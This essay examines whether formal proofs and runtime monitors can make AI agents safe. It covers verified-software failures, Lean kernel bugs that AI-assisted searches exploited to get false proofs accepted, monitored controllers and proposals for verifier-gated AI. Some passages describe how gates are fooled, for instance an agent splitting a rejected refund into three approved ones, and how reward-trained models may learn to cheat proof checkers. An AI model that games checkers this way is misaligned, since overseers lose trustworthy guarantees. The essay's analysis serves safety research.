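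The specifications for the load instructions described loading one byte, although the instructions load two or four. These errors would have been more serious if anyone had finished the proofs, because Lean marks an unfinished proof with the word "sorry", which anyone can search for, but has no marker for a specification that describes the wrong instruction.

It was also unclear which program the proofs described, because the published files did not record which version of SP1 the developers had extracted the constraints from. Gunton credits Succinct with listing its assumptions openly, but finds "significant misleading statements" in the announcement. He recommends proving a few theorems about the whole system instead of many about its parts, and having the build extract the constraints and check the proofs again after every relevant change. Succinct has another Lean project, which Reservoir's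 *SP1 Lean* page describes as linking the Rust code, an intermediate description of the circuits and the Sail model.

lean-zip and SP1 therefore went wrong in different places. Rereading lean-zip's theorems would not have led anyone to the runtime overflow, because it was in C++ code that they do not mention. SP1's gaps were all in the text of its published Lean files, including the assumption about JALR. An AI agent that reads theorem statements can find gaps like SP1's cheaply, whereas for the runtime somebody had to run the program.

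### False proofs that Lean accepted

In July 2026, people working with AI found errors in the Lean kernel. The Lean developers' notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) credit Patrick Hulin with finding the first, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This error let a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel make it accept a proof of anything. The practical effect was small, because such a program already had easier ways to cheat. The error did not affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from people or machines that might cheat. Comparator exports the finished proof to a plain data file and checks that file without running any of the author's code in the checking process.

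The second error got past comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel simplifies certain complicated type definitions before checking them. It could drop part of a definition at that stage without checking it, so a false proof could contain a nonsensical expression there without being rejected.

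The disproof also passed a roughly week-old version of nanoda, an independent Lean checker. nanoda did examine the part that the kernel dropped, but an unrelated bug made it accept the hidden expression. nanoda's author had already fixed that bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Lean's developers proposed a fix for the kernel error within an hour of Gopinathan's report, and in their notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) they urge users who check possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

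None of these accounts mentions a proof written in good faith that turned out to be wrong. The Collatz error required code that sends a definition straight to the kernel, because Lean's ordinary input checks would have caught it. Other proof assistants have had such errors too, including Isabelle, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* A CompCert developer would hit such an error only by accident, but an AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept may well find one, and it can look for an invalid proof that two checkers both accept.

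A third report, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), concerns Lean's compiled code, not its kernel. It describes a bug in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. Given a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Lean's `native_decide` command runs compiled code and adds the answer to a proof as an axiom. Trail of Bits used both versions to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction in a few lines.

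The company found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers finished fixing it five days after it was reported. A careful reader could have spotted the trick, because Lean lists the axioms behind a theorem on request, including the extra one. Any proof that uses this command is best treated as depending on the compiler.

Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, have a $256 bet on how long such a trick could survive expert scrutiny. Both expect AI systems to find more errors in Lean. Max bets that within a year someone will publish a flawed AI-written proof that passes comparator and takes experienced Lean users at least 48 hours to expose. He reasons that AI companies train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and that models trained by reward tend to learn to cheat. Thomas, who writes and reviews tools that extend Lean,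 bets against it. He argues that a false proof has to end up as an inert file that experts can inspect in many ways, and that a trick built to fool the kernel will usually look wrong in one of them. The Collatz disproof supports him so far. Lean reports an error if someone prints the disproof's faulty definition as ordinary source code and reads it back in, and Max and Thomas say that everyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat.

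## Controllers whose actions are checked against a physical model

A proof that a car won't hit anything must cover more than the program's inputs and outputs, so it needs a world model, a formal description of how the surroundings respond to each action. Several research groups have built controllers around such proofs. An untrusted controller, often a program that learns by trial and error, proposes an action. A small verified program, the monitor, checks whether the safety proof covers that action in the current situation. If it doesn't, the monitor substitutes an action that the proof does cover. This is the closest precedent for an AI agent gated by a verifier. In some experiments, researchers also measured what happens when the world model is wrong.

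### A car that must stop before an obstacle

Suppose a car is driving along a straight road towards a stationary obstacle. Six quantities describe the situation:

- x is the car's position and m is the obstacle's, so the gap is m − x.
- v is the car's speed.
- A is its greatest acceleration, and B is the deceleration its brakes provide.
- ε is the longest time between two decisions by the controller.

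A car that brakes from speed v travels v²/2B before it stops. As long as the gap is at least that long, the car can still avoid the obstacle by braking at once, and braking keeps this true. Accelerating might not, so the monitor has to look one cycle ahead. In the worst case, the car accelerates for the full ε seconds before the controller can change its mind. It then covers vε + Aε²/2, reaches speed v + Aε, and needs another (v + Aε)²/2B to stop. The gap must be at least the sum of the two distances. Multiplying by 2B and rearranging gives the condition under which the car may accelerate for one more cycle:

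2B(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2εv)

If the condition fails, the monitor makes the car brake.

At v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), with A = 2 m/s², B = 8 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the car needs a gap of about 27.5 metres. It travels about 2 metres while accelerating and 25.5 while braking.

Suppose the gap is exactly that long, but ice on the road cuts braking to 2 m/s². The monitor still calculates with B = 8, so it lets the car accelerate. A tenth of a second later, the car is moving at 20.2 m/s and the monitor orders it to brake. Stopping now takes 102 metres, so the car needed an initial gap of about 104 metres. It hits the obstacle at about 17.5 m/s (63 km/h). Every check passed, and the theorem is still true, because it is about a car that brakes at 8 m/s². As with the aquaplaning aircraft, the assumption about the environment was false.

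The designer could set B to 2 in the model. The car would then be safe on this ice, but at 72 km/h it would have to stay 104 metres from every obstacle, even on a dry road.

### How ModelPlex derives monitors

Proofs of this kind have the form

φ → [(ctrl; plant)*] ψ

Here ctrl describes the actions the controller may choose, plant consists of differential equations for the physics, and the star means that the two alternate any number of times. The formula means that if φ holds at the start, ψ holds after every possible run. For the car, φ is that it can still stop in time, and ψ is that it has not passed the obstacle. The ctrl part usually allows several actions in each situation, so the untrusted controller can pick the most useful one.

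Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, showed how to turn a proved model into monitors that run alongside the real system. There are three kinds:

- A controller monitor checks each proposed action before it takes effect and replaces it if the proved model would not allow it.
- A model monitor compares the latest measurements with the previous ones and checks whether the model can explain the change. If it can't, a fail-safe action takes over.
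- A prediction monitor checks whether an action would stay safe until the next cycle even if the physics differed from the model by up to a stated amount.

The running example is a water tank with level x and maximum level m. The controller chooses a net inflow f at least once every ε seconds, and f must not exceed (m − x)/ε. The controller monitor enforces that limit. The model monitor checks that after t seconds the level has changed by f × t, as it should if nothing leaks and the valves work.

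A useful monitor has to react while a safe action is still available. If it reacts only once the level exceeds m, the tank has already overflowed. Writing the monitor's conditions by hand is error-prone, so ModelPlex derives them inside a theorem prover and proves that any behaviour they accept fits the model. For an adaptive cruise control, the derived controller monitor has 78 arithmetic and logical operators, few enough to evaluate in every cycle, and the prover took 3.3 seconds to produce it.

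Mitsch and Platzer tested the monitors in a simulation of the tank with a two-second cycle. At 4 seconds, the controller chose an inflow that would have made the tank overflow. The controller monitor rejected it and drained the tank instead. From 12 to 14 seconds, extra water that was not in the model flowed into the tank. The controller monitor could not detect this, because the controller had acted correctly. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, and the fail-safe action kept the level below the maximum. Mitsch and Platzer note that the fail-safe action worked because the disturbance was small.

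An earlier design called Simplex also paired an experimental controller with a reliable backup. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex differs in that its monitors come with correctness proofs and check the system's physical behavior as well as the controller's decisions.

### Detection that comes too late

On the icy road, a model monitor would work correctly, but the car would still crash. The model predicts that the speed will fall from 20.2 to 19.4 m/s during the first cycle of braking. On ice it falls only to 20.0 m/s, so the monitor detects a mismatch a tenth of a second after braking begins. By then the obstacle is 23.5 metres away and the car needs 100 metres to stop. The car is already braking as hard as it can, so the monitor has no better action to switch to.

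The monitor also could not have detected the ice sooner from the car's speed. Until then the car had been accelerating at 2 m/s², which is still possible on the ice, so every measurement fitted the model. The model's braking figure was already wrong, but the error could show up in the measurements only when the car braked hard.

Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that the system may already be unsafe when a model monitor detects a deviation. Their prediction monitor is meant to solve this, but someone must state in advance how far reality may depart from the model. Without such a limit, they write, safety guarantees are impossible. A limit for the car that covered this ice would have to allow for braking as weak as 2 m/s², and the monitor would again require a gap of 104 metres. Assuming that the brakes deliver at least 2 m/s², instead of 8, would be a real improvement, but the longer gap would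 make the car less useful. In 2016, Mitsch and Platzer derived a prediction monitor only for the water tank, and they did 31 of the 135 proof steps by hand.

Because sensors have errors, a monitor that required readings to match the model exactly would raise constant false alarms, so it has to tolerate some deviation. In a more realistic version of the tank, the monitor accepts a reading if some combination of flow disturbance and clock drift within the stated limits would explain it. Passing this check shows only that the readings are compatible with the model, not that the model is right. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors do not reveal the whole state.

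Something the model leaves out can go unchecked until it does harm. If the model includes only the obstacle at m, but another stands in front of it, the car's position and speed will match the predictions until the collision.

The monitor also has to run as a program, and Mitsch and Platzer left the translation from formula to machine code for later work. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) filled this gap in *VeriPhy* with a chain of proofs in three theorem provers, leading from the verified model to an executable controller, which they tested on robot hardware. They say safety then depends on whether the physical environment behaves as modelled, which the monitors check during operation. VeriPhy removes much of the software that has to be trusted, but it would not prevent the car on ice from crashing.

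### Reinforcement learning under a monitor

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and learns to prefer actions that bring higher rewards. With a real car, some of those trials would end in crashes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) therefore let the learner choose only among actions that a ModelPlex controller monitor allows. They proved that if the model is accurate, the system stays safe during training and afterwards, whichever learning algorithm it uses.

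They tested this in a simulation where a car follows another and can accelerate, brake or keep its relative speed. After training, they ran the learned strategy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those from which no strategy could avoid a crash. In a second experiment, they made the model wrong by randomly shifting the cars' relative position by two units with a probability of 5%. The table gives the outcomes after 100,000 training steps.

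| Outcome | Monitored, accurate model | Plain learning, no errors | Monitored, 5% errors | Plain learning, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 10,492 | 5 | 10,561 |
| Falls too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 | 12,359 | 2,242 |
| Follows steadily | 473 | 72 | 484 | 45 |

The theorem predicts the monitored car's zero crashes, but the car fell behind and lost the car in front from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer point out that their safety condition would allow a car that always increases its distance. Their figures show that the monitored learner fell behind more often than the plain one, although they write the opposite. The plain learner is also a weak baseline, because after 100,000 steps it still crashed from more than four-fifths of the starting states.

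With errors injected, the monitored car crashed from three to seven of the starting states, depending on the length of training. A slightly wrong model therefore did not make the method fail completely, although the theorem no longer applied. Larger perturbations caused more crashes, with 41 at the highest setting, 50%.

Fulton and Platzer's algorithm lets the learner take any action once the observations contradict the model. They reason that a model known to be wrong can't justify restricting the learner. ModelPlex would switch to a fail-safe action at that point, but that action is proved safe only in the same model. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the learner for returning to situations that the model describes, which reduced the number of crashes from 41 to 34.

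### Keeping several models in play

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces the single model with a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof. The controller may take an action only if it is safe under every remaining model. After each step, the controller discards the models that are inconsistent with what happened. The theorem guarantees safety as long as one of the original models is accurate.

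The car could start with two models, one with B = 8 and an icy one with B = 2. At 20 m/s it would have to keep a gap of 104 metres to be safe under the icy model. It could then brake for a tenth of a second while still far from any obstacle. A drop in speed of 0.8 m/s would rule out the icy model, and the car could then use the shorter gap that is safe for B = 8. One version of the algorithm deliberately favours such experiments, provided they are safe under every remaining model.

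In Fulton and Platzer's main test, an unknown factor multiplied the simulated car's acceleration and changed between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, while the 2018 method had 204. But Fulton and Platzer had put the right kind of model into the candidate set beforehand. They also translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the program that ran was not verified.

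The theorem does not cover cases where the road changes or where none of the candidate models is accurate. A car that has ruled out ice and then comes to a frozen bridge has discarded the model it now needs. For a journey with several tasks, such as a crossroads followed by a pedestrian crossing, Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models at the start of each task, which helps only if the road changes at that moment. If no candidate is accurate, the observations may eliminate all of them. The published algorithm then permits every action, because "safe according to every remaining model" is trivially true when none remains.

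*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) continues this line of work, using safety proofs with parameters so that the restrictions on a controller can adapt.

### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents a related method for systems that can be described with a limited number of states. The designer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the agent never enters this area", and supplies a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm then finds the states from which the agent can remain safe whatever the environment does. The resulting shield blocks or replaces any action that would take the agent out of those states. The shield needs no information about how the learner works and can be far simpler than the learner.

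In all the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most they learned better, presumably in part because they spent no time on disastrous actions. The researchers say the method's main drawback is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes most of the work of writing that model. A single command generates it from a simulated grid world, and a program computes the shield once, before training begins. In one of these worlds, the agent must cross slippery ground beside lava. It may slip on any move, so a shield that accepted no risk might leave it unable to move. The program therefore calculates the lowest achievable probability of ending up in the lava, and the user sets a threshold for the risk the shield tolerates. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic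 Safety in MDPs* (2026) also deals with probabilistic guarantees.

The user of the 2026 tool does not have to write or even look at the model. This is reasonable in a simulator, because the model is generated from the same code as the simulated world. Nobody can generate a model of a real road this way, so these results are little evidence of how well a shield works when an assumption is false.

### ACAS X and the advice it gave

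ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that tells pilots when to climb or descend and when not to. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it as the successor to TCAS, which large passenger aircraft must carry. Its advice comes from an enormous table of scores, which an optimiser filled in by weighing collision risk against unnecessary warnings. Nobody can confirm that such a table is safe just by reading it.

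Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked it against a proof, working with the system's developers:

1. For each piece of advice, they wrote a formula for the positions and speeds at which following it is safe.
2. They proved that if the system gives only advice that satisfies its formula, the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.
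3. A program compared the formulas with the table's advice at 648.6 billion grid points.

The proof assumes that sensors are perfect, that neither aircraft turns, and that the other aircraft, called the intruder, keeps a constant vertical speed. It also assumes that the pilot responds within a set delay and accelerates at no less than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity.

With a three-second delay, the comparison flagged 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, where the table's advice could lead to a near collision but other advice would have been safe. With no delay, it flagged 2.4%. The remaining points include some where no advice could guarantee separation.

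In one flagged case, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. An intruder is approaching head-on, 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, and descending at the same rate. If neither pilot does anything, they swap heights and pass about 1,000 feet apart in about 22 seconds. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who obeys levels off about 155 feet above the starting height, and the intruder passes 67 feet below. Jeannin and colleagues traced the error largely to the table's inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers began to correct.

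Many of the flagged points are probably false alarms, because ACAS X can change its advice every second, while the proof treats advice as unsafe unless the pilot could follow it indefinitely. The check can also miss unsafe advice, because the system interpolates between grid points and can then choose advice that is not the best at any of the surrounding points. The comparison still led to design improvements while ACAS X was in development, which makes it one of the clearest practical successes of this kind of proof.

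Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* takes follow-up advice into account. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) models an encounter as a game, because two well-meaning pilots may still get in each other's way. The 2015 proof used a version of the safety formula that is awkward to compute, and Jeannin and colleagues separately proved it equivalent to the version they compared with the table. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) transfers the safety theorem itself to the computable version.

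Jeannin and colleagues also discussed with the developers whether to build the formulas into ACAS X. A monitor in the style of ModelPlex could check the final advice in flight and replace it if necessary. Such a monitor would have prevented the "do not climb" error. But the optimiser that produced the table allowed for either aircraft turning, climbing or descending, while the proof assumes that the intruder does none of these. If the intruder turned, the monitor could therefore replace good advice with advice that is safe only if the intruder flies straight.

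## What the record predicts for AI agents whose actions a verifier must approve

The earlier cases differ in what people proved and in how they looked for faults, yet the faults turned up in similar places.

| Case | Proved claim | Location of the faults | Kind of failure | Assumption written down beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | C code does only what its specification allows | cache commands, a register shared between guests, clearing of memory | false environment assumption | yes, on a public list |
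| CompCert | assembly program does only what the C program could do | front end, printing and expansion of instructions; gaps in the assembly definitions | unverified code; false environment assumption | unproved stages yes, gaps no |
| IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar | linearizability or causal consistency | 11 in shims, 2 in specifications, 3 in verification tools | unverified code; specification; proof tool | Chapar's reliable network yes, most others no |
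| FSCQ | recovery from a crash at any point | code joining Haskell to C | unverified code | unclear |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | correct results from certain modules | 9 in unverified code, 4 in specifications and proofs | unverified code; specification | in places that contradicted each other |
| lean-zip | decompressing restores what it compressed | archive code, Lean's runtime | unverified code | no |
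| SP1 Hypercube | accepted rows describe correct processor steps | a jump instruction; empty, missing or mistaken theorems | specification | in the Lean files, not in the announcement |
| Lean's kernel | (checks other proofs) | two errors in July 2026 | proof checker | yes, every Lean user relies on it |
| Monitored car, simulated | no crash if the model is accurate | position errors that the researchers injected | false environment assumption | yes |

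The table leaves out ACAS X, where the proof helped engineers find faults in advice that nobody had proved safe.

Two of the investigations include a full count of their findings. Fonseca and colleagues, who studied the distributed systems, and Kobeissi, who studied libcrux and hpke-rs, list 29 faults in total: 20 in unverified code, six in specifications or proofs, and three in verification tools. None of the 29 involved fully proved code breaking its specification.

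In seL4 and Chapar, assumptions failed even though they had been written down, but writing them down helped people work out afterwards which part had caused the failure.

These counts are biased in several ways. Testers concentrate on the parts that proofs don't cover because they expect bugs there. Monniaux and Boulmé, for example, audited CompCert's trusted code because nobody had proved it. Fonseca and colleagues' count could not include errors in a proof checker because they had ruled those out of scope. The counts also include only published bugs, which makes an open project such as seL4 look worse than one that fixes its bugs without reporting them. For most systems, nobody has published the figures needed to turn a count into a rate.

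The bias towards the edges can't explain the whole pattern. Csmith tested whole compilers and found no bugs in CompCert's proved passes. Gopinathan removed lean-zip's theorems before the agent attacked it, so the agent did not know which parts had been proved. The record is therefore good evidence of where failures tend to be, though not of their proportions.

### Proposals for provably safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed giving AI systems guarantees about their effects on the world. Such a system has three components besides the AI itself:

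- A world model describes mathematically what each output of the AI would do to its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the safety specification according to the world model.

In Jackson's terms, the world model is W and the safety specification is R, a condition on the environment. The AI's output takes the place of S, the machine's behaviour, and the verifier checks that R follows. The guarantee may be a proof, a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, or a weaker estimate that improves with more computation.

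Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by level. For world models, level 0 means having no model. Higher levels include simulators that nobody can inspect, then causal models that human experts have audited, and level 4 consists of formally verified simplifications of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the safety specification has to hold in every possible world. Verifiers are graded from 0 to 10, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees. Level 9 includes a formal proof that failure is impossible according to the world model, and level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for a person to read. One system can mix levels, for example by using a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

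People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing things a person might do and requiring the proof to cover all of them, without predicting which will happen. A model of a street could allow a pedestrian to step off the kerb at any moment. This is safer than relying on a prediction, but every behaviour added to the list rules out some of the car's actions, and a car that had to allow for anything a pedestrian could do might never be able to move.

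Their definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the safety specification. In the earlier cases, this was the kind of condition people most often failed to meet without noticing. A proof can still succeed when the world model omits a pedestrian, just as seL4's proof would still succeed if someone forgot a condition about virtual memory.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, made the stronger claim that proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. They argued that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely, and can require even an AI that nobody understands to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends.

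In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated method that analyzed a trained neural network and wrote Python code that does the same job. The researchers then used the verifier Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data. He calls this a toy example. It supports the idea that people can sometimes replace a network with a program they can prove correct. It provides little evidence about modelling the world, since the specification of addition fits on one line and refers to nothing outside the program.

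### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson thinks these proposals require far more from proof than engineers have ever obtained from it. His main example in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it malfunction, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If proof removed the software risk, the failure rate would fall from about 50% to about 40%.

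He then asks what it would take to prove that a machine for making DNA cannot produce anything harmful. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its harm. A model of the body would also need accurate starting data, and a Google project that mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection more bluntly, saying that such proofs would need something like a thousand years' progress in microbiology.

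A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that he was attacking a claim Dalrymple and colleagues had not made. They had proposed synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, and proving this does not require simulating bodies. The machine compares each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and the proof shows that it never synthesizes a sequence on the list. This answers the charge that the task is impossible, but completing the list remains difficult. The machine would make a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed, and the theorem would still be true. Its specification would be incomplete, like that of IronFleet's counter.

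Omohundro also replied to Dickson, in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He accepted most of the specific points but drew a different conclusion, because engineers can design systems to make proofs possible instead of verifying systems as they find them. He focuses on infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that limits what an AI can run on. An untrusted AI would send its designs or control actions with proofs, and a trusted checker would let through only those whose proofs pass.

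Another commenter pointed out a limit to this even when everything involved is software. A programmer can prove that a program never overflows a buffer, but proving that its ordinary, harmless-looking requests never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server would require a model of that server, including the bug. Rebuilding infrastructure as Omohundro proposes would reduce this problem by leaving fewer such servers. Until then, an agent with internet access acts on many programs that nobody has modelled.

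Part of the debate was about physics. Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), had warned that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Omohundro answered that the known laws already cover everything in ordinary human experience. A commenter objected that engineers don't derive their models from those laws; they use separate approximations for fluids, friction and semiconductors, and fit them to measurements. None of this would have mattered in the earlier cases, because the models left out facts that everybody knew: cars skid on ice, and aircraft tyres can slide on a wet runway.

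Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can't tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, is hardware that provably reveals tampering, with sensors that erase their secret keys if somebody opens them. That would deal with deliberate changes after manufacture, but ordinary mismatches have already happened, as with seL4's default build settings and SP1's published files.

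Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three answers. The world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. An AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

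The argument from dangerous AI is weaker than it looks, because an AI with a harmful plan only needs a model that is accurate about that plan, while a gate needs one that is accurate about every plan it might approve. The point about explicit assumptions is correct, and seL4's list shows how useful they can be, but this supports writing world models rather than trusting guarantees based on them.

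Dickson also doubted that AI would help in time. He expected it to help with proofs but not with modelling, and it has helped with proofs sooner than most people expected. On one benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust with the verifier Verus, and 27% in Lean. Models of human bodies and societies have not improved comparably, so Dickson's distinction matters more now that proofs are easier to produce.

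### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to build such a gate has moved towards a different goal. Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, and Dalrymple was the programme's first director. According to the revised programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. That demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

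In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research. Dalrymple explained in an interview with ARIA (2025) that AI companies would probably develop many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for it went to tools for writing and checking formal models. The programme also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems, such as supply chains, in favour of cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who has since become director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

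The web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in total funding. They will test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure, and one aim is to contain AI agents. A separate Oxford project, listed as active, works on formal certification of AI agents in the world. Most of the programme has therefore moved from using proofs to check what AI does in the world to using AI to prove things about software.

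ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and to politics. It did not cite a failed experiment, so the change is not evidence that gates don't work. But the change does leave gates in open environments largely untested for some time, because the programme ends in late 2027.

Cybersecurity is also where the earlier record applies most directly. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), limits the task to attacks that consist of "sending bits through wires". It excludes tricking employees, misconfigured systems, tampering with suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30 to 40% of the cost of all cyberattacks. Within those limits, people wrote every part of the environment, and it can in principle be described completely.

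The call also warns that the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may leave out real attacks, and the trusted computing base may contain false assumptions. ARIA therefore planned for an independent red team to attack every project's work. In each eight-week cycle, a project team spends six weeks building and proving a component while the red team can watch. The red team then has a week to try to break it, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

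### Checking a language-model agent's tool calls

Today's language-model agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, for example to send an email or pay an invoice. A gate can check each request against a formal policy before the request goes through, a much more modest task than proving something about the physical world. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, and Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services discuss policy checks and future guardrails for agents in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *The Great Security Update*.

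Suppose a shop lets an agent give refunds, and its policy has two rules:

1. The order must belong to the customer in the conversation.
2. The amount must be at most £100.

The checker is a short program, so somebody could prove that it never forwards a request that breaks either rule. The proof would hold whatever the language model produced, even if a customer's messages had led it to misbehave. This is an advantage over training the model to refuse, which nobody can prove will always work.

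Now a customer persuades the agent to refund £300 for an order that cost £100. The checker rejects the request. The agent then requests three refunds of £100, and the checker approves all three. The policy limits each refund, but the shop wanted to limit the total for the order. Its programmers can add a rule about the total, but the checker must then record earlier refunds. If the agent can also issue gift vouchers, they need a rule that limits the combined value of refunds and vouchers.

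The proof also relies on things outside the checker. Every payment has to go through the checker, the customer database has to record correctly who placed the order, and the payment service has to handle a repeated request as the shop expects. If a reply gets lost and the agent resends the request, the shop may pay twice, which is the same problem as with IronFleet's counter.

These problems are familiar from verified software, and programmers know how to handle them individually. They are manageable here because the policy concerns requests with a fixed format. Misleading emails have no fixed format, so a checker for the rule "Never send an email that misleads the recipient" would need a model of what the recipient knows and will conclude. Its proof would be only as reliable as that model.

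### Does the record carry over?

The argument from verified software to gated agents goes like this:

1. Proved parts of verified software have rarely broken their specifications.
2. Most known failures came from unverified code, specifications, and models of the surroundings.
3. A verifier-gated agent depends on the same kinds of parts.
4. So most of the harmful actions that its gate lets through will come from there too.

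The claim about proved parts has the best support, but most of that support comes from people who wrote proofs in good faith. Errors in the checker, like the two in Lean's kernel, may matter more once an AI has a reason to look for them. They are also the easiest to deal with. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a proof. A gate can also require two independent checkers to agree, and each repair to a checker protects every later proof.

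A gated agent almost certainly has the same kinds of parts. One program has to translate the proposed action into the formal statement that the verifier checks, and another has to carry out that action and no other. The gate also needs sensor data on the state of the world. The faults in Verdi and libcrux were in this sort of code. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proofs get easier to produce, and ARIA is funding tools that help people inspect them.

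A proof about an agent depends far more on unproved assumptions than a proof about a kernel does. A processor's manufacturer builds the chip to match a manual, so a kernel developer who wonders whether a cache command can fail can look it up or try it. Even so, seL4's developers missed the cache fault for years. Nobody built a hospital ward or a street to match a description, so a world model's developers have to write the description themselves, without knowing when it is complete.

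A kernel's assumptions stay mostly the same for a given platform, and once developers repair a fault, it is gone from every later run of the new version. An agent's next action, however, may depend on facts that no earlier action involved, such as whether a particular bridge has frozen or a supplier's website shows current prices. Thousands of successful actions are therefore weaker evidence about the next action than thousands of hours of running a kernel are about its next hour.

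The agent differs from the earlier cases mainly in how it searches. CompCert's register allocator proposes an answer for a proved checker to examine, but it does not favor wrong answers that would pass. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan will choose one that exploits a mistake in the world model if the mistake raises that plan's score above those of plans that don't exploit one. This can happen without any intention to deceive. Current models are also good at finding mistakes that people have overlooked for years. ARIA cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system.

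This makes the argument's conclusion more likely, because it gives us reason to expect more failures in models and specifications. But it undermines a more comforting version of the argument, in which gated agents would be about as reliable as seL4 because they use the same kind of proof.

### Ten thousand actions

Suppose that each time an agent acts, there is a probability ε that some assumption behind the proof is false in a way that matters. Dalrymple and colleagues use this set-up to show how a world model's uncertainty carries over to the guarantee. If the failures are independent, the chance that the assumptions hold for all of n actions is

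(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000 and n is 10,000, the chance of no failures is about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%, even though every action had a valid proof and each had a 99.99% chance of resting on true assumptions. To keep the chance of any failure below 1%, ε would have to be about one in a million.

A runtime monitor that caught nine out of ten false assumptions early enough to prevent harm would cut the 63% to about 10%. The timing matters because the monitor on the icy road worked perfectly and the car still crashed.

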